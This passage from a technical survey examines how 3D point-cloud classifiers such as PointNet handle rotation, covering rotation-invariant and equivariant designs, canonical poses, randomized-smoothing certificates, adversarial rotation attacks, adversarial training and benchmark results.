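The proof assumes nothing about h, so it holds for any weights and any number of points, and the max pool does not affect it. Every correctly classified object has a certificate for general rotations up to 180°, so the certified accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy. TPC's certified accuracy dropped to 55.5% at 15°.

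Distances and angles capture everything about an object's shape except its handedness. A left shoe and a right shoe, for example, have the same distances and angles.

### Invariant features

A cloud of 1,024 points has 523,776 pairs, so practical networks don't use them all. *ART-Point* (Wang, Yang and Tao, 2022) lists the usual features as distances and angles between nearby points, and quantities computed from the whole cloud, such as each point's distance from the centre.

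RIConv++ (Zhang, Hua and Yeung, 2022) describes each neighbourhood relative to a local reference axis, a direction computed from the neighbouring points. This can be the direction in which the points spread least, which is roughly perpendicular to the surface. The axis rotates with the object, so the angle between it and the line to a neighbour doesn't change. But noise that moves the neighbours also tilts the axis, which shifts every feature measured from it. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the poor noise robustness of RIConv and its successors to these axes.

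### Equivariant layers

A layer is equivariant if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. In 2021, Deng, Litany and colleagues introduced Vector Neurons, which achieves this by making each feature a 3D vector instead of a single number. Weighted sums of these vectors are equivariant because R(av + bw) = aRv + bRw for any rotation R.

An ordinary ReLU, applied to each coordinate, makes the length of the output depend on the orientation of the input vector. It turns (1, −1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), which has length 1. Rotating the vector by 45° about z first gives (1.41, 0, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so the output has length 1.41. Vector Neurons replaces the ReLU with a rule that compares each vector with a second one computed from the same features. If the angle between them exceeds 90°, the rule removes the part of the first vector that lies along the second. Rotating both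 vectors together doesn't change the angle between them, so the output rotates with the input.

The network's final label must stay the same when the point cloud rotates. Dot products between the network's vector features are invariant to rotation, by the same identity as in the proof, so ordinary layers can use them to classify the point cloud.

### Standard poses

The remaining approach rotates each cloud to a standard pose before classifying it, without changing the network. The pose is usually set by the cloud's principal axes, which are the direction in which its points spread most, the perpendicular direction in which they spread most after that, and the direction perpendicular to both. These axes rotate with the object, so coordinates measured along them don't change, and an ordinary PointNet can take them as input.

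The axes don't fix a pose uniquely, because each one can point either way, which gives eight coordinate systems, four of them mirror images. If the spreads along two axes are nearly equal, rounding can also swap the order of those axes, and allowing for all six orders gives 48 systems. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) runs the network on the cloud in all eight systems, or in all 48 when the spreads are close, and averages the class scores. This still fails when two spreads are exactly equal, as for a perfectly square table top, because any two perpendicular directions in that plane are then equally good axes.

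Picking one coordinate system by a rule takes less computation. Chowdhury and colleagues order the axes by spread and choose the signs of the first two so that the sum of the cubed coordinates along each is positive. This fixes the third sign, because the result must not be a mirror image. If an object is nearly symmetric along an axis, that sum is close to zero, and moving one point slightly can flip the axis.

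The order of the axes can also change abruptly. For example, four points at (±1, 0, 0) and (0, ±0.99, 0) spread most along x. If the last two move outward by 0.02, the points spread most along y, and the standard pose turns by 90°. The two points that didn't move now enter the network 1.41 away from their previous positions. A pure rotation doesn't change the spreads, so it doesn't cause such jumps, but noise, a taper or a shear can.

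Chowdhury and colleagues applied the rule, without retraining, to five standard networks trained on ordinary poses. Accuracy then barely changed with the rotation angle, but average accuracy on clean objects fell from 91.3% to 73.7%. Under strong noise it fell from 68.3% to 52.7%, which they attribute to noise moving the axes. Retraining on the standard poses would probably recover part of the loss, but they did not test this.

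### Why no rule removes the jumps

*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that there is no continuous rule for choosing a standard pose for 3D clouds of three or more points in a fixed order. The proof reduces the problem to two points in a plane and then uses topology.

In that small case, one rule turns the pair until the first point lies on the positive x-axis. It fails when that point is at the centre, because the smallest move in any direction then decides the orientation. Using the second point instead fails in the same way when that point is at the centre. The poses from the two rules differ by the angle between the points, so a combined rule would have to turn the pair gradually through that angle as it changed from one to the other. When the angle is near 180°, the turn could go clockwise or anticlockwise,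 and switching between the two makes the pose jump.

The theorem also applies to learned rules, so a network cannot learn a continuous one. Dym and colleagues found jumps in a trained standard-pose system for point clouds. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) uses the theorem to explain the weak performance of some of these methods. But the theorem concerns ordered lists of points, while PointNet treats clouds as unordered. Whether a continuous rule exists for unordered clouds is an open question.

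Dym and colleagues prove that, for rotations in the plane, averaging over a finite number of equally weighted poses cannot remove every jump, and they conjecture the same in 3D. They remove the jumps by giving each pose a weight that fades to zero before the pose becomes undefined. In 3D this takes up to n(n − 1) poses for n points, or 4,032 runs of the network for 64 points and about a million for 1,024.

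### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers usually store coordinates to about seven significant digits, so rotating a cloud slightly changes the distances between its points. This is normally harmless, but when two points are almost equally far from a third, rounding can change which one counts as its nearest neighbour.

The proof also assumes that when the network thins out the cloud between layers, as many do, its choice of points doesn't depend on orientation. Farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen, uses only distances, so it selects the same points in any orientation if it starts from the same point. If the starting point is random, the predicted label can change even when the object doesn't move. Keeping one point per cell of a fixed grid breaks invariance because a rotated object falls across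 the cells differently.

These details seem to matter in practice. Chowdhury and colleagues rotated 300 ModelNet40 objects in 10° steps about four kinds of axis, which gave 144 combinations of axis and angle. Each of the two Vector Neurons networks had exactly the same accuracy in all 144. The accuracy of RIConv++ ranged from 90.7% (272 objects correct) to 94.7% (284), so at least 12 objects were classified correctly at some rotations and incorrectly at others. The same was true of at least 25 objects for RISurConv, a later network of the same family.

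The results fit exact invariance for Vector Neurons but do not confirm it for RIConv++ and RISurConv, although Chowdhury and colleagues take the flat curves of all these networks as confirmation. The constant results for Vector Neurons suggest that the objects' points were the same at every angle. The variation in the other two networks' results therefore probably comes from inside the networks, perhaps from random subsampling or unstable local axes. An object's scores can change in this way even when the average drift is zero. Before relying on the proof for a particular object, one would need to check the code or at least compare that object's scores across rotations.

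An invariant network also can't use the direction of gravity. Schuchardt and Günnemann had to merge 6 and 9 into one class when they tested rotation-invariant networks on handwritten digits. If objects always stand upright, a network can receive each point's height along with the distances between points. The network is then invariant to every z-rotation and can still distinguish a bowl from a dome, but the proof no longer covers tilts.

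Wang and colleagues argue that invariant features and equivariant layers both reduce accuracy on already aligned objects, though the size of the loss depends heavily on how the networks are trained.

### Twisting, tapering and shearing

The proof doesn't cover twisting, tapering or shearing, because they change the distances between points. The points (0.6, 0, 0.5) and (0.6, 0, −0.5) are 1 apart. A twist of 60° increases this distance to 1.17, a shear of 0.2 along x to 1.02, and a taper of 0.2 to 1.007.

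A twist changes neither a point's height nor its distance from the vertical axis, so a classifier that received only those two numbers for each point would be invariant to all twists and all z-rotations. However, it couldn't distinguish a square column from a round one of varying thickness, or four table legs from a ring of many legs, so it would probably be too inaccurate to be useful.

### Joining invariance with smoothing

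Randomized smoothing can add a guarantee against changes that invariance doesn't cover. Schuchardt and Günnemann smooth a rotation-invariant network with independent normal noise on every coordinate and prove that it stays invariant. The proof works because this noise has the same distribution in every direction, so rotating a cloud and then adding noise gives the same distribution of clouds as adding noise and then rotating. Since the network gives a cloud and its rotated copy the same label, each label is equally likely for noisy copies of either one.

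Ordinary smoothing guarantees the label for every cloud within some ℓ2 distance r of P. Because the classifier is invariant to rotation, the guarantee also covers every rotation of those clouds. A cloud is covered if it lies within r of P after the rotation that best aligns the two. A standard matrix decomposition gives this rotation directly, without a search.

Schuchardt and Günnemann tested the method on ModelNet40 with clouds of 1,024 points, using PointNet averaged over the principal-axis poses. They displaced each cloud by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1, rotated it by up to 10° about a random axis and recorded how often the correct label was certified. With a noise level of 0.1, ordinary smoothing certified almost no clouds at 2°. The share certified by the invariance-aware method stayed nearly constant up to 10°.

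Ordinary smoothing collapses because small rotations move a cloud farther than the method can certify. The clouds have an average ℓ2 norm of 19.17, so a 2° turn about a typical axis moves a cloud by a total of about 0.5, while the certified radius can't exceed 0.32 with 10,000 samples at this noise level. The flat curve for the other certificate follows from the theorem, so it isn't separate evidence about the network.

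Schuchardt and Günnemann also derive the strongest certificate possible given the vote share and the invariance. In theory it is always stronger than the simple one, unless the attack is a pure rotation. But in their ModelNet40 comparison it never certified a cloud that the simple certificate missed, and it took an average of 6.3 seconds to compute, so the simple certificate is the better choice in practice.

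Both certificates require the network to tolerate noise, which many invariant designs do poorly. At noise levels above 0.25, the smoothed networks classified fewer than half of the objects correctly. The jumps of the principal axes make the networks lose votes in the same way, but they don't invalidate a certificate, because smoothing doesn't need a continuous network.

The same argument should extend TPC's certificate for tapers, which also uses noise on the coordinates. With an invariant network, a certificate for tapers of ±0.5 would also cover any rotation applied afterwards. A z-rotation could also come before the taper, since the order makes no difference. The certificate would not cover tilting the object before tapering it, because the taper then widens a different part of the object. For twists, TPC draws random twists about the vertical axis, so the smoothed classifier would be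 invariant only to z-rotations. No published experiment seems to have tested these combinations.

Deterministic certificates could also benefit from invariance, because the argument about rotated copies applies to any certified set of clouds. Schuchardt and Günnemann noted in 2022 that no deterministic certificates existed for rotation-invariant networks. To produce them, a verifier like 3DCertify would need tight linear bounds on the square roots and divisions used to compute distances and angles, or on principal axes, which can change discontinuously.

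## Attacks and benchmarks: tests without proof

For classifiers without built-in rotation invariance, most of the evidence about robustness to rotation comes from tests. If an attack changes an object's predicted label, that object can't be certified on that network, so the certified ratio can't exceed the share of objects on which the attack fails. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because the search may have missed the rotations that change the label.

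Benchmarks usually report accuracy at each of several angles. The share of objects classified correctly at every angle cannot exceed the lowest of these accuracies, because those objects are also correct at the worst angle, but the share can be much lower. For example, if each object is misclassified over its own tenth of the circle, and those tenths are spread evenly, accuracy is 90% at every angle even though no object is classified correctly at all of them.

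### Searching for a rotation that fools the network

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, searched for rotations that cause misclassification using Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options while learning which ones succeed most often. The search needs only the network's predicted labels. They divided the range of the three angles into boxes, 64 in most experiments, and gave each box a probability distribution over its unknown success rate. For each try, the search draws a guess at the success rate from each box's distribution, picks the box with the highest guess and rotates the object by random angles from that box. The distributions start out flat, so after three successes and one failure a box has an estimated success rate of 4/6, and later tries often go there. The estimates carry over from one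 object to the next.

The targets were PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and RS-CNN (a network that learns from the geometric relations between neighbouring points), with ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points. All four had been trained with random rotations about the vertical axis only. When any rotation was allowed, one try changed the predicted label of 80% to 93% of the correctly classified objects, depending on the network, and ten tries changed 96% to 98%.

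A stronger attack uses the network's weights. It starts from the rotation the search found and, if the label hasn't flipped, adjusts the nine entries of the rotation matrix by gradient descent. The resulting matrix A is generally no longer a rotation, so Zhao and colleagues limit the distortion by penalising the spectral norm of AᵀA − I. This norm is the largest relative change in squared length that A causes in any direction, and it is zero for a rotation.

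They ran both attacks on PointNet with smaller and smaller ranges. The last column follows from the second.

| Range of each angle | Flipped by rotation alone | Flipped by rotation plus deformation | Cap on the certified ratio for rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±45° | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| ±22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| ±11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% | 30.5% |
| ±5.6° | 18.0% | 98.2% | 82.0% |
| ±2.81° | 5.5% | 95.5% | 94.5% |

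The paper's abstract reports the 95% success rate within ±2.81° but omits that rotation alone reached only 5.5%. Among the objects in that test that needed deformation, the penalty averaged 0.356, equivalent to stretching the object by 16% in one direction or squeezing it by 20%. The largest penalty was 2.6, which stretches the object to almost twice its length. The ±2.81° range limits only the starting rotation. Rotations of any size carry no penalty, and the published algorithm does not stop gradient descent from turning the object further.

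Lorenz and colleagues cite the 95% as a result for 3D rotations and conclude that certification on the same model cannot go beyond such small angles. If that were right, at most about 5% of objects could be certified for ±2.81° on that PointNet, and 3DCertify's 58.7% for three-axis rotations of ±5° on its own PointNet would need explaining. The figures for pure rotation remove the conflict because they allow up to 94.5% of objects to be certified at ±2.81° and 82% at ±5.6°. 3DCertify's ratios of 72.8% at ±2° and 58.7% at ±5° are well below those limits.

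The caps don't strictly apply to 3DCertify's network, which has no T-Nets and takes 64 points instead of 2,048. Zhao and colleagues also trained their network with random scaling, shifts and noise. An attack on 3DCertify's own network would help, but Lorenz and colleagues do not report one. At 100 tries each, attacking the 38 objects that it failed to certify at ±5° would take only 3,800 runs of the network, which is very little computation. Each label that flipped would be a failure of the network and not of the bounds.

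Zhao and colleagues also stress that objects altered to fool one network usually fool the others, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Objects altered to fool PointNet fooled DGCNN 80.6% of the time, while a single try of the rotation search fooled DGCNN 79.6% of the time.

### Training on adversarial rotations

The obvious defence is to train on rotated objects, but this can lower accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues randomly rotated every training object about all three axes, PointNet's mean accuracy fell to 69.5%. Rotating only 10% to 30% of the objects kept accuracy around 90%, but rotations still fooled the network about 80% of the time.

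Wang and colleagues instead train on rotations that are especially hard for the network. Their attack in *ART-Point* works on the angles directly, so the result is always a pure rotation. Back-propagation gives the gradient of the network's error L with respect to each coordinate, and the chain rule turns these into a gradient for each angle. For the z-axis it is

∂L/∂φ = Σ (−y · ∂L/∂x + x · ∂L/∂y),

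summed over all points. The attack picks the axis with the largest gradient, turns the object by 0.01 radians (0.57°) in the direction that raises the error, and repeats this ten times from a random starting rotation.

Training directly on the attacked objects led to overfitting, because the attack produces a narrow set of rotations. Wang and colleagues therefore attack PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN and store the angles they find in a pool sorted by class. They then train the target network once, for 200 passes over the data, rotating each object by angles from its class's pool. This works because harmful rotations often transfer within a class. Alternating between attack and training gave similar results but took eight to ten rounds.

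The accuracies on ModelNet40 were:

| Network | Training | Attacked | Randomly rotated | Not rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | random rotations | 55.6% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| PointNet | ART-Point | 85.6% | 84.3% | 85.5% |
| DGCNN | random rotations | 65.6% | 85.7% | 87.6% |
| DGCNN | ART-Point | 91.5% | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| DGCNN with Vector Neurons | random rotations | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.2% |

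The gain over random rotations is large for PointNet, on both rotated and unrotated objects. The numbers in the "attacked" column are harder to believe, because a search for the worst rotation should lower accuracy at least as much as a random rotation does, yet both ART-Point networks score higher under attack. The attack is probably too weak to test them, since ten steps of 0.57° can't move an object more than about 5.7° from its random start. Sorting the pool by class may also have taught the network to associate certain orientations with certain classes, in which case the attack's choice of angles could help the network classify them.

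The paper's other results add to the doubt. The attack's success rate is 99.5% on an ordinary PointNet and 12.8% on the ART-Point version. If the attack made ART-PointNet misclassify 12.8% of the objects it otherwise gets right, accuracy should fall from 85.5% to about 75%, unless the attack also corrected many mistakes, but the accuracy in the table is 85.6%.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that ART-DGCNN beats every invariant and equivariant network in their comparison. On randomly rotated objects, it leads Vector Neurons by 0.3 points, or about 7 of 2,468 objects. Vector Neurons has the same accuracy at every rotation, up to numerical error, whereas ART-DGCNN's 90.5% is an average over random rotations. ART-Point is good evidence that training can make a standard network much more accurate under rotation, but it doesn't establish the accuracy at the worst angle.

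### Benchmarks from 2020 to 2026

Taghanaki, Luo and colleagues (2020) built *RobustPointSet*, an early benchmark, from six altered versions of ModelNet40, with noise, missing parts, occlusion, sparse points, shifts and random rotations. They trained networks only on the original objects, without augmentation. Nine standard networks scored 88% to 93% on the original test set and 8% to 13% on the rotated one, where random guessing would score 2.5%. Two rotation-invariant networks lost much less accuracy. SPHnet stayed at 79.2%, and PRIN fell from 73.7% to 68.6%.

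Taghanaki and colleagues then trained on the original objects and every altered version except the rotated one. Accuracy on rotated objects stayed between 8% and 14% for the standard networks, so training on noise, shifts and missing parts did not make them robust to rotation. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since anyone who expected rotated objects would include them in training.

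By 2026 the question had become whether training can replace built-in rotation invariance. Chowdhury and colleagues compared ten networks: five standard ones, three rotation-invariant ones from the RIConv family and two that use Vector Neurons. They tested each network on five datasets (two of CAD models, one of product scans and two of scanned indoor spaces) under five perturbations (rotation about each of three axes, noise and occlusion), which gives 250 combinations.

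Their statistics are more careful than usual in this field. They fixed the hypotheses in advance and chose the number of objects to give a test an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 0.05 in cosine similarity. A finding of "no drift" means little if the test was too small to detect one. They later found that nearly all of their null results had come from tests with at least a 97% chance of detecting a drift of that size.

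The drift measure covers only the change between 80° and 120°, so a network whose features have already shifted substantially by 80° can look stable. For rotations about one horizontal axis, PointNet's drift was −0.210, meaning that its features were closer to the original at 120° than at 80°. Accuracy is easier to interpret. PointNet correctly classified 89% of unrotated ModelNet40 objects and 61% after a turn of 120° about the vertical axis.

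Chowdhury and colleagues then retrained all ten networks with an extra term that rewards similar features for an object and for its rotated, noisy or partly hidden copies. They tested the results on ModelNet40-C, a set of 15 corruptions that other researchers had designed. Over three training runs, the best standard network, PointNet++, averaged 82.3% and the best invariant one, RIConv++, averaged 82.1%. RIConv++ was 2.2 points ahead in one run and 2.3 points behind in another, so one run isn't enough to rank them.

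This training did not help against shear. The ten networks averaged 79.4% accuracy on the shear corruption before the training and about a point less afterwards. Training on rotated, noisy and occluded copies without the extra term lowered shear accuracy by 5.6 points. Training for rotation therefore can't replace a shear certificate, or even training on shear.

For rotation, they also trained the five standard networks on a wider range of angles and tested them at the same angles as the invariant networks. On average, PointMLP, the best of the five, was 3.7 points less accurate than RIConv++, while PointNet was 9.1 points less accurate and PointNet++ 10.4 points. The gaps were about as large without rotation as at 120°, so the wider training range removed most of the dependence on angle but lowered accuracy everywhere. For DGCNN, accuracy on unrotated objects fell from 95.0% to 84.7%.

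The wider training used angles 30° apart with up to 8° of random variation, which leaves gaps that were absent from training. PointNet++ did as well inside the gaps as outside them. In an earlier sweep with 30 objects instead of 300, the deficit seemed to start at particular angles, but this pattern disappeared in the larger sample.

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that standard networks can now match rotation-invariant architectures on average over many corruptions, but that only built-in invariance is exact without the loss of accuracy from wider training. They recommend built-in invariance where objects tumble freely or scans come in any orientation.

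That seems a fair reading of the averages, which cover ten ModelNet40 classes chosen to exclude nearly symmetric objects such as bottles. The paper reports accuracy at each angle, but not how many objects keep the right label at every angle. The same data would show this, since the sweep ran every object at every angle. That count would be a much tighter upper bound on certified accuracy than the accuracy at the worst angle.

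### Turning the points is not rescanning the object

All these rotations move stored points, whereas a new scan of a turned object records different ones.

The visible surface changes as an object turns. After a chair has made half a turn, the sensor records its back, and hardly any of the original points remain. Even small turns change the point density. For a distant sensor, the number of points on a flat panel is proportional to the cosine of the angle by which it is turned away from the sensor. A panel at 60° gets half the points it would get face-on, and turning it another 10° away removes about a third of those. Parts of the chair also hide other parts, as when an armrest blocks the seat.

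Simulations suggest that occlusion and lidar scanning reduce accuracy more than rotation does. The ten networks tested by Chowdhury and colleagues averaged 82.0% accuracy on ModelNet40-C's rotation corruption, 43.4% on its occlusion corruption and 36.4% on its lidar corruption. Training on partly hidden objects raised the last two figures by 10 and 13 points, to roughly 50%.

Rotation invariance doesn't solve the problem either. Another test removed the points that would be hidden from a random viewpoint. The harshest setting left about 300 of 1,024 points. With a classifier that compares an object's features with each class's average, accuracy fell from 90% to 48% for PointNet, from 91% to 31% for RIConv and from 87% to 32% for DGCNN with Vector Neurons. The invariance proof still holds for each partial cloud, but it doesn't guarantee that different partial clouds of the same object get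 the same prediction.

PointNet's lower accuracy on the real scans of ScanObjectNN is consistent with this, but Taghanaki and colleagues point out that the dataset mixes clutter, missing parts and other changes in both training and test sets, so it can't show how much each one lowers accuracy. All ten networks in the 2026 benchmark drifted more under noise on ScanObjectNN than on ModelNet40. But there, too, the benchmark rotated the stored scans, so those results don't show what happens when someone turns the object and scans it again.

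A certificate for rescanning would have to bound where each sensor ray lands. As a chair turns, a ray can jump from the armrest to the backrest behind it. The recorded coordinates are discontinuous at that angle, so a Taylor expansion like Taylor3D's would not apply.
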